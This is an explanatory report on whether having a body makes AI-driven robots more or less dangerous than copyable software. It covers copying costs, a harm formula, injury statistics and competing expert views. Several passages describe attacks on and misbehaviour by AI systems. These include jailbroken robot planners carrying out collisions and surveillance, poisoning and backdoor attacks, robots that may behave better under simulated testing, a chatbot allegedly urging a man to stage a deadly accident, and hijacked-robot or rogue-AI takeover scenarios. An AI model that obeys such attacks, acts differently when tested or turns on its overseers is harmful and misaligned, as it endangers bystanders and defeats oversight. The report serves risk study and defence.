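# Autonomous robots and software compared: how having a body, and being hard to copy, shapes the size of their risks

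## What a robot is, and why a program copies more easily than a machine

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors. Examples include factory arms, delivery drones, driverless cars and robot vacuum cleaners, and some of the newest robots run on the same kind of artificial intelligence (AI) as chatbots. Anyone who has a program can copy it in minutes, whereas each additional robot needs parts, a factory to build it, a power supply, transport and repairs. People disagree about whether this makes robots less dangerous than software. Much of the answer depends on how many machines one fault can affect, how much damage each machine does, and how soon someone can stop them.

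### Robot, controller, fleet, embodied AI

The usual definition of a robot, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) glossary *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), is a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means driven by motors or other powered parts. Autonomy is the ability to do intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in. A robot vacuum cleaner has enough autonomy to qualify because it finds its own way around furniture. An arm that only follows a distant operator's hand movements does not, and ISO classes it as a "robotic device" instead. ISO's draft of the next edition keeps the same definition of a robot.

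The controller determines what the robot does next. In the vacuum cleaner, it is the program that changes the robot's course after it bumps into a table leg. ISO's definition of a controller includes the electronics as well as the code, but the code matters most for copying because it is the only part that can be sent electronically. The code may run on the robot or on a remote server.

A fleet is all the robots that run the same controller or depend on the same online service. One company's driverless taxis are a fleet even if no two of them ever meet. If their driving software misreads a certain road sign, every car misreads it. A weakness present in every unit is called a shared flaw, and the discovery of one such flaw, or a single bad update, can affect the whole fleet.

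Embodied AI is the newest of these terms. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, use it for AI systems that perceive the physical world, act in it and learn by doing so. One example is a household robot that can unpack a bag of groceries with little prior information about what is in it, which robots had already done in demonstrations when they wrote. They describe embodied AI as an overlap between industrial robots, which have bodies but often little capacity to reason, and chatbots and virtual assistants, which can reason but have no body. They also admit that the term is partly a marketing device to set recent work apart from ordinary robotics. Many of the newest systems use a robot foundation model, a large trained model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. The model is a file that can be copied like any other, but somebody has to build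 each robot's body.

### What a second copy of a program costs

A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can send a copy in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes, and the sender keeps the original.

A terabyte is a realistic size for a large model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the software developer Willison (2026), gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Downloading it takes about 21 minutes on the same line and about 35 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

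Recipients can pass the file on as well. If everyone who holds the one-terabyte file sends it to one new machine in each round of 13 minutes and 20 seconds, there are 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or about two and a quarter hours, and nobody has had to manufacture anything. This optimistically assumes that every machine has a fast connection and an empty disk.

A file on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, though, and running a model of this size takes a lot of hardware. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic for AI models. On the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, however, a user describes getting the model to work on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, spread over two machines. Starting it from cold took 13 minutes, about as long as the file transfer in the example above.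 A deployment guide from Google Cloud also uses 16 chips, of a newer type. A desktop computer has far too little memory to run the model. Each H200 holds 141 gigabytes, and the weights alone fill more than eleven of them, before the model has any room to work in.

This single copy handled 54 requests at the same time. It produced 147 tokens a second in total (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is not quite three a second for each request, compared with 16.8 when it handled only one. A single set of weights in memory can therefore do the work of dozens of agents, though each is slower than it would be alone. At that rate, a thousand simultaneous streams of work would occupy about 300 chips, and a million about 300,000. The measurements come from one user, on chips older than those the model is meant for, and total output was still rising at 54 requests, so a well-run data centre would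 need fewer chips, though still a lot of them.

Kimi K3 can also be rented. Most of the companies that host it charge $15 per million tokens of output, according to Willison. One stream at 16.8 tokens a second produces about 60,000 tokens an hour, which costs roughly 90 cents. Input text costs another $3 per million tokens. The price presumably covers the host's processors and electricity, and the charges continue for as long as the program runs.

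So a powerful AI system is far easier to copy than to run. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a research note that its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, describes as rough. It argues that a developer will be able to run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas the millionth perfect humanoid robot would come years after the first. The claim about software holds only for a developer that already has the chips. A thief who steals the system's weights would still have to rent or hijack a data centre to run them. This limit barely applies to smaller programs such as ordinary malware, which runs on whatever office computer it infects.

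### What a second robot costs

Making another robot requires motors, gearboxes, batteries, sensors and a frame. These costs are lowest at Unitree, a Hangzhou company that leads the market in humanoids (robots of roughly human shape). *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) puts the price of its G1 humanoid at $27,300 before tax and the gross margin at 67 percent, so each one would cost about $9,000 to make. Actuators, the powered joints, account for 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. These are outsiders' estimates, based on an examination of the robot's design and conversations with component makers and buyers, and they may be off by a fair amount.

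These figures are also far below those that most discussions still use. eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* quotes a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate of $30,000 to $150,000 to manufacture a humanoid, and warns that it is out of date. Forethought uses the same range. The gap is partly due to falling costs and partly to the G1's limited abilities. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, early units could hold two kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds before they had to cool down. With bent arms, they could hold two or three kilograms for two or three minutes, and then needed half an hour or more to recover. Unitree has since improved the motors. Still, a robot that costs $9,000 to make is some way from the tireless all-purpose worker that forecasters tend to assume, and it would be a mistake to treat $9,000 as the cost of making such a worker.

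Robots also take longer to produce than software takes to copy. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids and 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 alone, or about 15 a day. At that rate, a thousand humanoids would take the company more than two months, while a thousand copies of the one-terabyte file took an afternoon. The gap will narrow as production grows, and Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025. But Forethought tentatively estimates that even robots that build more robots would take about a year to double for the first time.

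A finished robot also has to be shipped to its buyer, who may be in another country. Customers abroad brought in about 44 percent of Unitree's main revenue in 2025. After delivery, the robot needs charging, and when a joint eventually wears out, someone has to come with a spare part and replace it.

Sixteen data-centre chips almost certainly cost more to buy than one G1 robot. But those chips can serve dozens of users at once, thousands like them are already installed in data centres, and whoever controls them can switch them from one model to another in a quarter of an hour. There is not yet a comparable stock of idle robots that could be given a new controller.

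A body affects the cost and time of copying a system, and also how quickly the system acts, how far it reaches, who notices, and what anyone can do about it afterwards.

| | Software | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one more | About 13 minutes per terabyte at 10 gigabits a second, plus start-up (13 minutes for Kimi K3 on 16 chips) | Months to years for a new production line; an existing one turns out a steady trickle (Unitree: about 15 humanoids a day in 2025), and delivery comes on top |
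| Cost of one more | Almost nothing for the file; about 90 cents an hour for one stream of Kimi K3's output | About $9,000 to make a G1, on the estimate of Knuhtsen and colleagues, then energy, transport and repair |
| Speed of action | Up to many operations a second; a large model may take half a minute over a full answer | Motors, weight, heat and battery charge set the limit |
| Reach | Any connected computer that lets it in, in any country | People and objects within travelling distance |
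| Visibility | Low; the traces are in logs that someone has to read | High to anyone nearby, lower at night or in an empty building |
| Reversibility | Backups restore deleted files; nothing recalls stolen data | Owners can replace broken goods; many injuries are permanent |
| Ways of stopping | Withdraw its access, shut down the servers, find every copy | Emergency stop, loss of power, a locked door; but a drone that stops in mid-air falls |

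Some of these entries are tendencies with many exceptions. A program that controls a chemical plant can do physical damage without any robot, and a small drone may be gone before a bystander understands what it was. Connected robots belong in both columns, because a faulty or malicious update reaches a fleet at the speed of a file transfer and its effects then unfold at the speed of a moving machine, among people. Perlo and colleagues note that robots that run on language models inherit the models' weakness to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model carry out a request it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak that would produce a bad answer in a chat window can cause a collision in a robot.

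### A formula for the size of the harm

A simple product keeps these differences in order:

harm = N × f × h × T

N is the number of units that share a controller or a flaw, f is the fraction of them that act at the same time, h is the harm each one does per hour, and T is the number of hours until someone stops them. For software, N counts only running copies, so a shortage of chips limits it.

An invented example shows how the factors trade off. A driverless forklift loses track of its position in a warehouse and wrecks $10,000 worth of stock an hour for two hours. With one forklift, N and f are both 1, so the harm is 1 × 1 × $10,000 × 2 = $20,000. A bug in an invoicing program also lasts two hours, and causes overpayments that cost the owner of each computer running it $1 an hour. The program is installed on 100,000 computers, and half of them are running it at any moment, so the harm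 is 100,000 × 0.5 × $1 × 2 = $100,000. The bug does five times as much harm as the forklift in total, although each running copy does only a ten-thousandth as much damage per hour.

Robots do not always cause less total harm than software. If the forklift is one of 500 with the same flaw, and 50 of them go wrong together, the harm is $1 million.

The formula gives the size of an event once it has begun, but not how likely the event is. It needs a single unit for h, and there is no agreed way to put a crushed hand and a stolen database on the same scale. It also assumes that the four factors stay fixed during the event. If the number of units grows, because a program is spreading or machines are building machines, the harm has to be added up hour by hour with a new N each time. The factors also affect one another. A large h tends to shorten T, since people notice a forklift going through a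 wall sooner than they notice a missing dollar.

Disagreements about the risks of robots and software are mostly about which of these factors will dominate. Some people think a body keeps the danger small, because N can grow only as fast as factories build robots, and T is limited when bystanders can see a robot and cut its power. Others think a body makes AI more dangerous, because a heavy machine with motors can injure or kill people directly, which raises h. A third group considers copyable software the larger danger, with or without robots. They argue that N can grow quickly because a program can spread across computers that already exist, and that it can do physical damage through other people and their equipment.

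## The view that a body keeps the danger small

A robot can be in only one place at a time. It runs on a battery, moves no faster than its motors allow and wears out with use. Anyone who sees it coming may be able to shut a door on it or knock it over. People who think a body keeps the danger small argue that these limits hold however clever the controller becomes, because a better program can pick a better route but cannot put more energy in the battery. In the formula N × f × h × T, they expect h, the harm each robot does per hour, to stay low, and T to be short because somebody will step in.

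### What one robot can do on one battery

A small humanoid robot might weigh 35 kilograms, about as much as an eleven-year-old child, and have a top speed of two metres a second, a slow jog. If its battery stores half a kilowatt-hour and lasts two hours, the robot can use 250 watts on average, a quarter of what a small electric heater uses. The full battery holds 1.8 million joules, about as much energy as four tablespoons of petrol release when burned.

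If the robot could keep up its top speed for the full two hours, it would cover 14.4 kilometres and then stop. If it had to return to its charger, it could travel at most 7.2 kilometres from it. Carrying anything would shorten the trip, and the motors might overheat, as those of early G1s did. The robot also needs a socket for each recharge, and someone can switch that socket off.

The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed. For the humanoid, that is ½ × 35 × 2² = 70 joules, about the energy of a seven-kilogram bowling ball after it falls one metre, which could break a foot but not bring down a wall. A driverless car that weighs 2,000 kilograms and travels at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) has ½ × 2,000 × 15² = 225,000 joules, more than 3,200 times as much. The car is 57 times as heavy as the humanoid and seven and a half times as fast, and because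 energy rises with the square of speed, mass and speed contribute almost equally to the difference. A low speed therefore limits the harm a small humanoid can do by running into someone, but the same reasoning does little to show that cars are safe.

A humanoid's fall can also involve much more than seventy joules. If the middle of its body drops by 60 centimetres, gravity adds about 200 joules, and the motors may add more. Rodney Brooks explains how the motors add energy in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Today's humanoids have stiff legs and keep their balance by driving strong electric motors hard whenever they start to tip. The extra energy goes into the ground through the feet if the robot recovers, but if it falls anyway, the energy stays in the legs, which swing freely and hit whatever is in the way.

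A larger robot is more dangerous when it falls. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that its motors must put in eight times the energy. A fall releases sixteen times the energy, because the robot also drops twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He was once too close to a Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, when it fell, and he has not dared go near a walking one since.

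Brooks's advice to stay three metres away from these machines is a warning, but it also fits the view that the danger is small. A person who keeps that short distance is safe from a falling robot, but distance gives no protection from a program that can reach their computer.

### Clumsy hands and slow adoption

Brooks is better known for his doubts about what humanoids will be able to do. He has built robots for decades, and his former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of them to factories. Humanoid makers promise a machine that can do any manual job, which requires hands about as good as a person's. Researchers have worked on robot hands for more than 65 years, yet most industrial robots still use suction cups or two fingers that open and close in parallel. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

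Several companies hope to solve the problem by training on videos of people using their hands. Brooks thinks this will fail because video does not record touch or force, which people rely on when they feel for keys in a bag. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from published videos that current robots work to a precision of one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

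His essay is about business plans, and he does not argue that clumsy robots are harmless. But the same clumsiness would hinder harmful tasks that need hands, such as rewiring a machine or repairing another robot. It matters much less for blocking a road or knocking someone down, and a drone does not need hands.

Experts disagree widely about how long the clumsiness will last. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids that can replace people in manual work within decades. Scientific American quotes his forecast that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, and contrasts it with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who in March 2025 called it "a few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia's chips go into robots, and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse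 robots, which some investors have told him humanoids will soon make pointless.

Brooks also expects hardware to stay expensive. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines that move real loads cannot shrink as computer chips did. They are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four, which is only two halvings, while computing went through many more. The G1 is already much cheaper than that would suggest, but Brooks was talking about machines that can lift what people lift, and the G1 is too weak to do so.

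Events since his essay suggest that the limit on skill may not last as long as the limit on energy. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) mentions that Tesla is ending production of some electric cars to make room for its humanoid, Optimus, which shows Tesla's confidence in the robot but is little evidence of its dexterity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes a system called ENPIRE, in which AI agents that write code try to improve robots without a person at each step. The system resets the robot's surroundings after every attempt and checks the result. It can run several robots in parallel while the agents study the logs, consult research papers and rewrite the training code. Clark thinks it hints at how a very capable AI might try to act in the physical world, but he calls the current examples "suggestive at best". If such methods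 work, a software update could make a clumsy robot skilful, though it could not make the robot's battery larger.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, give a different reason to expect a slow build-up. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and diffusion, which is society's adoption of those products. They argue that diffusion is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which "took decades". He also describes a loop in which a system has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows improvement. A later summary on their website, also called AI as Normal Technology, adds that risks arise when people deploy a system rather than when they develop it, which gives companies and governments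 many chances to intervene.

The argument is meant to apply to all AI, including software with no body, but it is stronger for robots, since each machine needs a buyer, a place to work and often a safety approval. It covers only the uses that people treat as dangerous, though. Companies can sell robot vacuum cleaners and toy drones without waiting decades for permission, and Unitree already sells humanoids by the thousand although their hands are still poor. Slow adoption also delays the harm without setting an upper limit on it. If robots spread over thirty years instead of three, people have longer to find the faults, but the robots still end up in wide use.

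### An army needs factories

The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses physical limits to argue against the most extreme case, an AI that takes over the world. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarised his early arguments against such scenarios. In a later essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, he wrote that nobody can control the world without "manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. Few if any robots at the time could repair power lines or replace failed servers, so an AI that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity.

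In a reply to a reader, Lee imagined an AI that had a trillion dollars, could do the work of a million people, and wanted to build enough weapons to defeat humanity. In most rich countries it would need a permit for a large factory, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. It would have to hire skilled workers, and some of them would realise what they were building and report it. On a deserted island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, which could take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Many small secret workshops could make small arms, but Lee thinks a world war also requires heavy equipment that only large plants can make. He concludes that governments would stop the project long before it became a global threat, though he concedes that a superintelligent AI might think of something he has not.

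This is a good argument against a secret robot army, but it is less convincing if the robots are already in homes, warehouses and streets because people bought them for ordinary work. The factories that make them have permits, the workers there have nothing to report, and the danger begins only when someone else takes control of the robots. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) start from this possibility in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They point out that millions of robots are already in use and warn that robots like these may one day be "a software update away" from serving an enemy.

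Lee accepts part of this. He agreed with another reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His remedy is to keep AI out of weapons and key infrastructure, so his optimism depends both on the physical limits and on people choosing to maintain them.

### Forty-one deaths in 26 years

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, so if bodies made robots very dangerous, there should be signs of it in the injury records. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) looked for robot-related deaths in the government's census of fatal injuries at work. The census has no separate code for robots, so he searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about three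 every two years.

In 34 of the 41 cases, the robot was fixed in place. Thirty-two of the descriptions mention a robot hitting the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

The number of deaths barely changed, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Over roughly the same time, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000. Each robot may have become much safer, but these figures can't establish that, because the deaths are American, the installations are global, and the study has no figure for how many people worked near the machines. The descriptions became more detailed over the years, so the search should have missed fewer of the recent deaths, which makes a hidden rise in deaths less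 likely.

The total is also uncertain. Layne thinks he probably missed some cases, because his keyword list left out words such as "manipulator" and some descriptions were very short. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier count of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015 by researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the agency where Layne works. That is about 50% more deaths than Layne counted, over a period two years shorter. The two counts may have defined "robot" differently. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* says that a standard classification of robot injuries would help, and describes investigators in Washington State who also have to search by keyword. Even the higher count averages fewer than three deaths a year.

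Non-fatal injuries are harder to summarise. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, singles out finger amputations and recommends sensors that can detect a single hand or foot. These injuries are terrible, but each accident harms someone within reach of the machine, as the view predicts.

However, the low count is at least as much evidence that cages work as that the robots themselves are safe. Traditional industrial robots mostly work inside cages, away from people, and do one job. Many of the deaths happened after someone went into the cage to fix something. In a 1984 case, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. Household humanoids and delivery robots have no cages.

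The first known American death caused by a robot, at a car plant in 1979, also counts against the idea that people quickly notice when a robot does harm. The robot's arm struck a worker and carried on with its task, and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

Only seven of the 41 deaths involved mobile robots. In one case Layne describes, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. Layne expects exposure to grow as mobile robots and robots that work beside people become more common. He warns that automated cars, trucks and industrial vehicles have the mass and speed to kill, and notes that some had already killed people. His count covers only deaths at work, so it would leave out someone killed by an automated car while walking home, or a child killed by a household robot.

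### Energy that the robot does not have to carry

More basically, the energy calculation covers only what a robot can do with its own battery and weight, but a robot may also be able to release energy stored elsewhere. Opening a valve or pressing a switch takes a few joules at most, and the resulting harm depends on what the valve or switch controls.

For example, a tank of ten million litres of petrol holds about 320 trillion joules, roughly 180 million times as much as the humanoid's battery. A fire would release this energy over many hours, and some of the fuel might never burn. But even a thousandth of the energy would be far more than the robot could produce by hitting things until its battery ran out.

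Vermeer and colleagues build their worst case around the hundreds of tanks full of oil and gas that stand close together near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. In their scenario, a hostile state, or an AI acting against human wishes, takes control of robots, driverless vehicles and drones and uses them to carry explosives to the tanks. Other driverless vehicles block the highways to stop fire engines and ambulances, and automated locomotives block the railway.

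About a million people live or work in the area, and the blasts, fires or chemicals could reach them. The attack would also damage a significant part of the country's capacity to refine and distribute fuel, and disrupt a third of its container shipping. Afterwards people would no longer trust robots, and if robots had taken over repair work, there might be too few trained workers to do it.

Vermeer and colleagues give no probability for this scenario, which assumes artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when this might arrive. The million is the number of people at risk of exposure, and far fewer might be killed or injured. Somebody would still have to obtain and load the explosives, and Lee's point about suspicious workers and officials applies to that step as much as to a weapons factory.

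The objection does not depend on the details, though. A robot only as strong as a child can still start a fire too large for any child to put out. Its battery limits how far it can travel and how much it can carry, but not how much damage it can do once it arrives.

### Guarding the tanks

Defenders of the view can reply that the same is true of people. An 80-kilogram adult walking into a fuel depot at 1.5 metres per second has 90 joules of kinetic energy, hardly more than the small humanoid, but could still burn the depot down. Depots therefore have fences, cameras and guards, and walls around the tanks to contain spills. A fence that keeps out a person with a lighter will usually keep out a walking robot with one, and a guard has less reason to hesitate before breaking a robot than before hurting a person.

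This reply restores much of the original argument. A robot has to reach the tank before it can release the energy, and on the way it has all the limits of a body. Vermeer and colleagues partly agree. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing good practice for computer-controlled machinery could reduce the danger "if properly applied". That condition matters because a precaution does not protect a site whose owner has not paid for it.

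Existing defences were also designed for human attackers, who can be frightened off. The threat of prison or injury does not deter a robot, and the person who hijacked it may be in another country. Drones can fly over a fence. The hardest robot to keep out is one that works at the depot, because the guard opens the gate for it every morning. The owner can ban robots from the area around the tanks, but would then lose their labour there.

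Guards also make sense only where a lot of energy is in one place. A few hundred tanks beside a port are worth fencing and guarding overnight, but nobody can guard every gas cooker and parked car. A household robot could start a fire that kills a family in any home with a gas cooker. To cause a disaster on the scale of the port scenario this way, a hijacker would need a great many robots to act before their owners learned to switch them off.

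## The view that a body makes AI more dangerous

People who think a body makes AI more dangerous start from the fact that a robot can act physically without anyone's help. A robot with a working hand can open a fuel valve itself, while a chatbot has to get a person to do it, and that person may refuse, ask questions or call the police. Proponents of this view add that physical damage is hard to undo, that no simulation matches the real world, and that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose robot might do. In the formula N × f × h × T, they expect a body to raise h, the harm each unit does per hour. Some of their arguments also imply a longer T, because the robots would be hard to switch off.

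Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four kinds in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (2025), a position paper presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The physical risks are deliberate attacks and accidents. The informational risks include cameras and microphones that move around people's homes, and false claims from a machine that its owner has come to trust. The economic risks include lost manual jobs, wider inequality and the growing power of whoever owns the robots, and the social risks include biased treatment, unclear liability and unhealthy attachments. The paper accepts that many of these extend problems that software already causes. Having a body matters more for some risks than for others. Bias, for example, may lead a peacekeeping robot to injure a passer-by, whereas a biased program may turn down a loan. Because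 the paper argues a position, the evidence for its claims has to come from other people's experiments.

### Nobody in between who might refuse

The Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit that launched in 2026, emphasizes that an AI with a body doesn't need a person to carry out physical actions for it. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (Häon and Stocking, 2026), the Institute's founding paper, describes a lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot. Gemini allegedly gave a man the address of a real storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck, its digital records and the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. Häon and Stocking think that an AI with a robot body would not have had to rely on a person.

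The story is an odd choice, because the man does not seem to have refused. He waited for a truck that did not come, as a robot would have. Häon and Stocking also say that the chatbot's behaviour came out of a long conversation with him, and that they know of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted. This is only partly reassuring, because home robots will also have long conversations with their owners.

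A refusal matters more when an order needs many people to carry it out. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab called Convergent Robotics, give the example of a military coup. Its leaders need soldiers, who may refuse. If robots replaced most of them, the number of people who had to agree could drop from thousands to a few at the top. No robot can currently replace an infantry company, and Perlo and colleagues note that armies do not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat.

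Häon and Stocking concede that, for now, an advanced AI system could certainly get people to do something more easily than it could make a robot do it. They expect this to change because companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build robot foundation models and humanoids. They may be right, but investors have been wrong about robots before, and Häon and Stocking are also asking for donations to a field they describe as having almost no money.

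### Damage that nobody can roll back

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026), an Oxford researcher and one of Perlo's co-authors, uses the example of a kettle to show that physical injuries can't be undone. A robot pouring boiling water makes the same movement, with the same tilt and flow, whether the water lands in a mug or on a child. In a chat window, poor judgement produces a wrong fact, and the user can ask again.

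Some physical harm is delayed and indirect. Alt and colleagues imagine a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, and an automated laboratory that makes and releases a dangerous compound. They say existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. A robot that gently handed the toddler the knife would pass any test of how hard it can hit someone.

Software can also do permanent harm, and not only by leaking data. Häon and Stocking themselves mention allegations that chatbots contributed to suicides. The difference is one of degree, because more of a robot's mistakes are permanent, and they happen too fast for anyone to review them first.

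Robots are also getting faster. In Beijing in 2026, according to Barez, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, down from more than two and a half hours the year before. At its average speed of about seven metres a second, the 35-kilogram humanoid from the earlier calculation would have about 850 joules of kinetic energy instead of 70. The runner had a pre-mapped track, its own lane and a support crew behind it, so its time doesn't show what a robot can do in a crowd. But it does suggest that household humanoids may not stay as slow as they are today.

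### A test world that is never quite the real one

A software company can test a program on an exact copy of the system it will run on, because that system is itself data. Developers who simulate a robot's surroundings have to guess at friction, lighting and how a dog will behave. As a result, models that learn in simulation often behave differently in the physical world, a problem that Perlo and colleagues call by its usual name, the "reality gap". Real-world tests avoid this gap, but they are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as putting a toddler in front of a robot to see whether it gives her a knife.

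*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could steer a small wheeled robot through errands in a real building, such as delivering butter. At first the robot would try to drive down stairs. Once the researchers told the model that it had wheels, it began to avoid stairs, but it often could not tell them from ramps. When it moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to the researchers, it drove over the edge. A simulator would have revealed this problem only if it had included stairs and accurately reproduced the robot's clumsy steering.

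Alt and colleagues also worry that advanced robot models may learn to recognise a simulation and behave better in it than elsewhere. They infer this from the behaviour of language models and cite no case of a robot doing it. If they are right, a more realistic simulator would help, but a robot could pass every simulated test and still be unsafe.

### Controllers that run on the robot

A company that keeps a chatbot on its own servers can log requests, block some of them and cut off a user. Häon and Stocking argue that robot makers will lose much of this control because they have good reasons to run the model on the robot itself. A slow or broken connection can make a moving robot dangerous, which is why self-driving cars already make their driving decisions on board. If the model runs on the robot, the provider can't see what each owner asks for. An owner or a thief may also be able to retrain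 the model until it stops refusing requests.

The models are small enough for this. Sharrock and colleagues report that the humanoid robot maker Figure used a 7-billion-parameter language model in its Helix system. The model is one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3 and would take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

However, many robots still depend on a server for part of their computation. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) say that robots that use a language model to plan their tasks usually send their requests to a central model. This is compatible with what Häon and Stocking say, because many robots divide the work between two models. One decides what to do next ("pick up the cup"), and the robot can often wait a second for its answer. The other moves the joints and has to respond faster than that. A provider could therefore still check such a robot's plans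 even if the model controlling its movements ran on board, as long as the maker had not moved the planner on board too.

On-board controllers could also make a fleet slower to stop. Alt and colleagues point out that someone might have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut the robots down or change their software. A permanent connection would avoid those visits, but it would also give attackers a way in. They add that a dexterous robot might remove safeguards from its own hardware, which a chatbot on a server cannot do.

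### No fixed path to fence off

Engineers can work out how far a factory arm reaches and put a fence around it. Barez argues that this approach fails for robots that run on foundation models. For example, a robot told to clean up a spill interprets a kitchen it has never seen and makes up its own plan. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026) similarly says that traditional robot safety often assumes fixed constraints that engineers can define in advance.

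This argument goes too far when applied to caged robots. A fence keeps a fixed arm away from people whatever program is running it, because the program doesn't change the arm's reach. But customers want the new robots to work outside the fence, among people, on tasks that change from hour to hour. Even there, engineers can calculate how fast and how strong a robot is. Barez himself asks for an emergency brake and for zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter, which would make little sense if nothing about the robot were predictable.

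Self-driving cars also operate among people without a fence between them, but their safety record may not carry over to household robots. Barez argues that roads have lanes, traffic lights and laws, while a kitchen has none of these. Alt and colleagues add that a car is safe when it touches nothing, whereas a household robot has to touch things all day. A rule against contact would stop it from helping someone out of bed.

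The safety training of chatbots may not fill the gap either. A chatbot can refuse every request for a bomb recipe, but a robot can't refuse every request to pour hot water, so it has to notice where a child's hand is. Häon and Stocking describe a further difficulty. Developers build many of these models by taking one that has learned from text and images and training it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control, until it responds with movements. A refusal that the original model learned for text may not carry over to movements. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, call for layers of safeguards that take the robot's situation into account. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* reports their view that efforts to align AI with human values fall "dangerously short" in robots, despite substantial progress with chatbots.

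### What attackers have made robots do

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three systems: a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used the language model GPT-3.5, a wheeled Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia. The systems refused direct requests for harmful actions. The researchers then used a program called RoboPAIR to reword the requests automatically, for up to ten rounds, and all three systems complied 100 percent of the time. The requests included collisions with people and covert surveillance. In one trial that Barez describes, a robot dog picked out crowds as the best places to leave an explosive.

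Robey and colleagues call the robot dog the first commercial robot to be jailbroken. The dog used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. The model ran on OpenAI's servers rather than in the dog, so keeping a model off the robot did not prevent a jailbreak. In the Dolphins test, the model made driving plans for seven short video clips, and no car was involved.

Some later attacks work without a harmful instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which misleading cues in a robot's surroundings led to dangerous behaviour two and a half times as often as an earlier attack by voice. Alt and colleagues mention trials with real robots in which writing on posters and bags had a similar effect, even when the light and the viewing angle changed. *JailWAM* (2026) tests attacks on newer models that predict how a scene will change as they choose their movements.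 In simulation, its instructions caused more unsafe behaviour than the comparison methods in all four such models, and they also worked on two models with a different design.

Other researchers give a model a backdoor by tampering with it during training, so that it works normally until it meets a chosen signal. The example in the news in October 2026 was MuTRAP, an attack by Al Nahian and colleagues that the robotics conference IROS accepted for its 2026 meeting. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, describes a hacked robot that stabs a "human" hand, and reports success rates near 100 percent "across various robot models".

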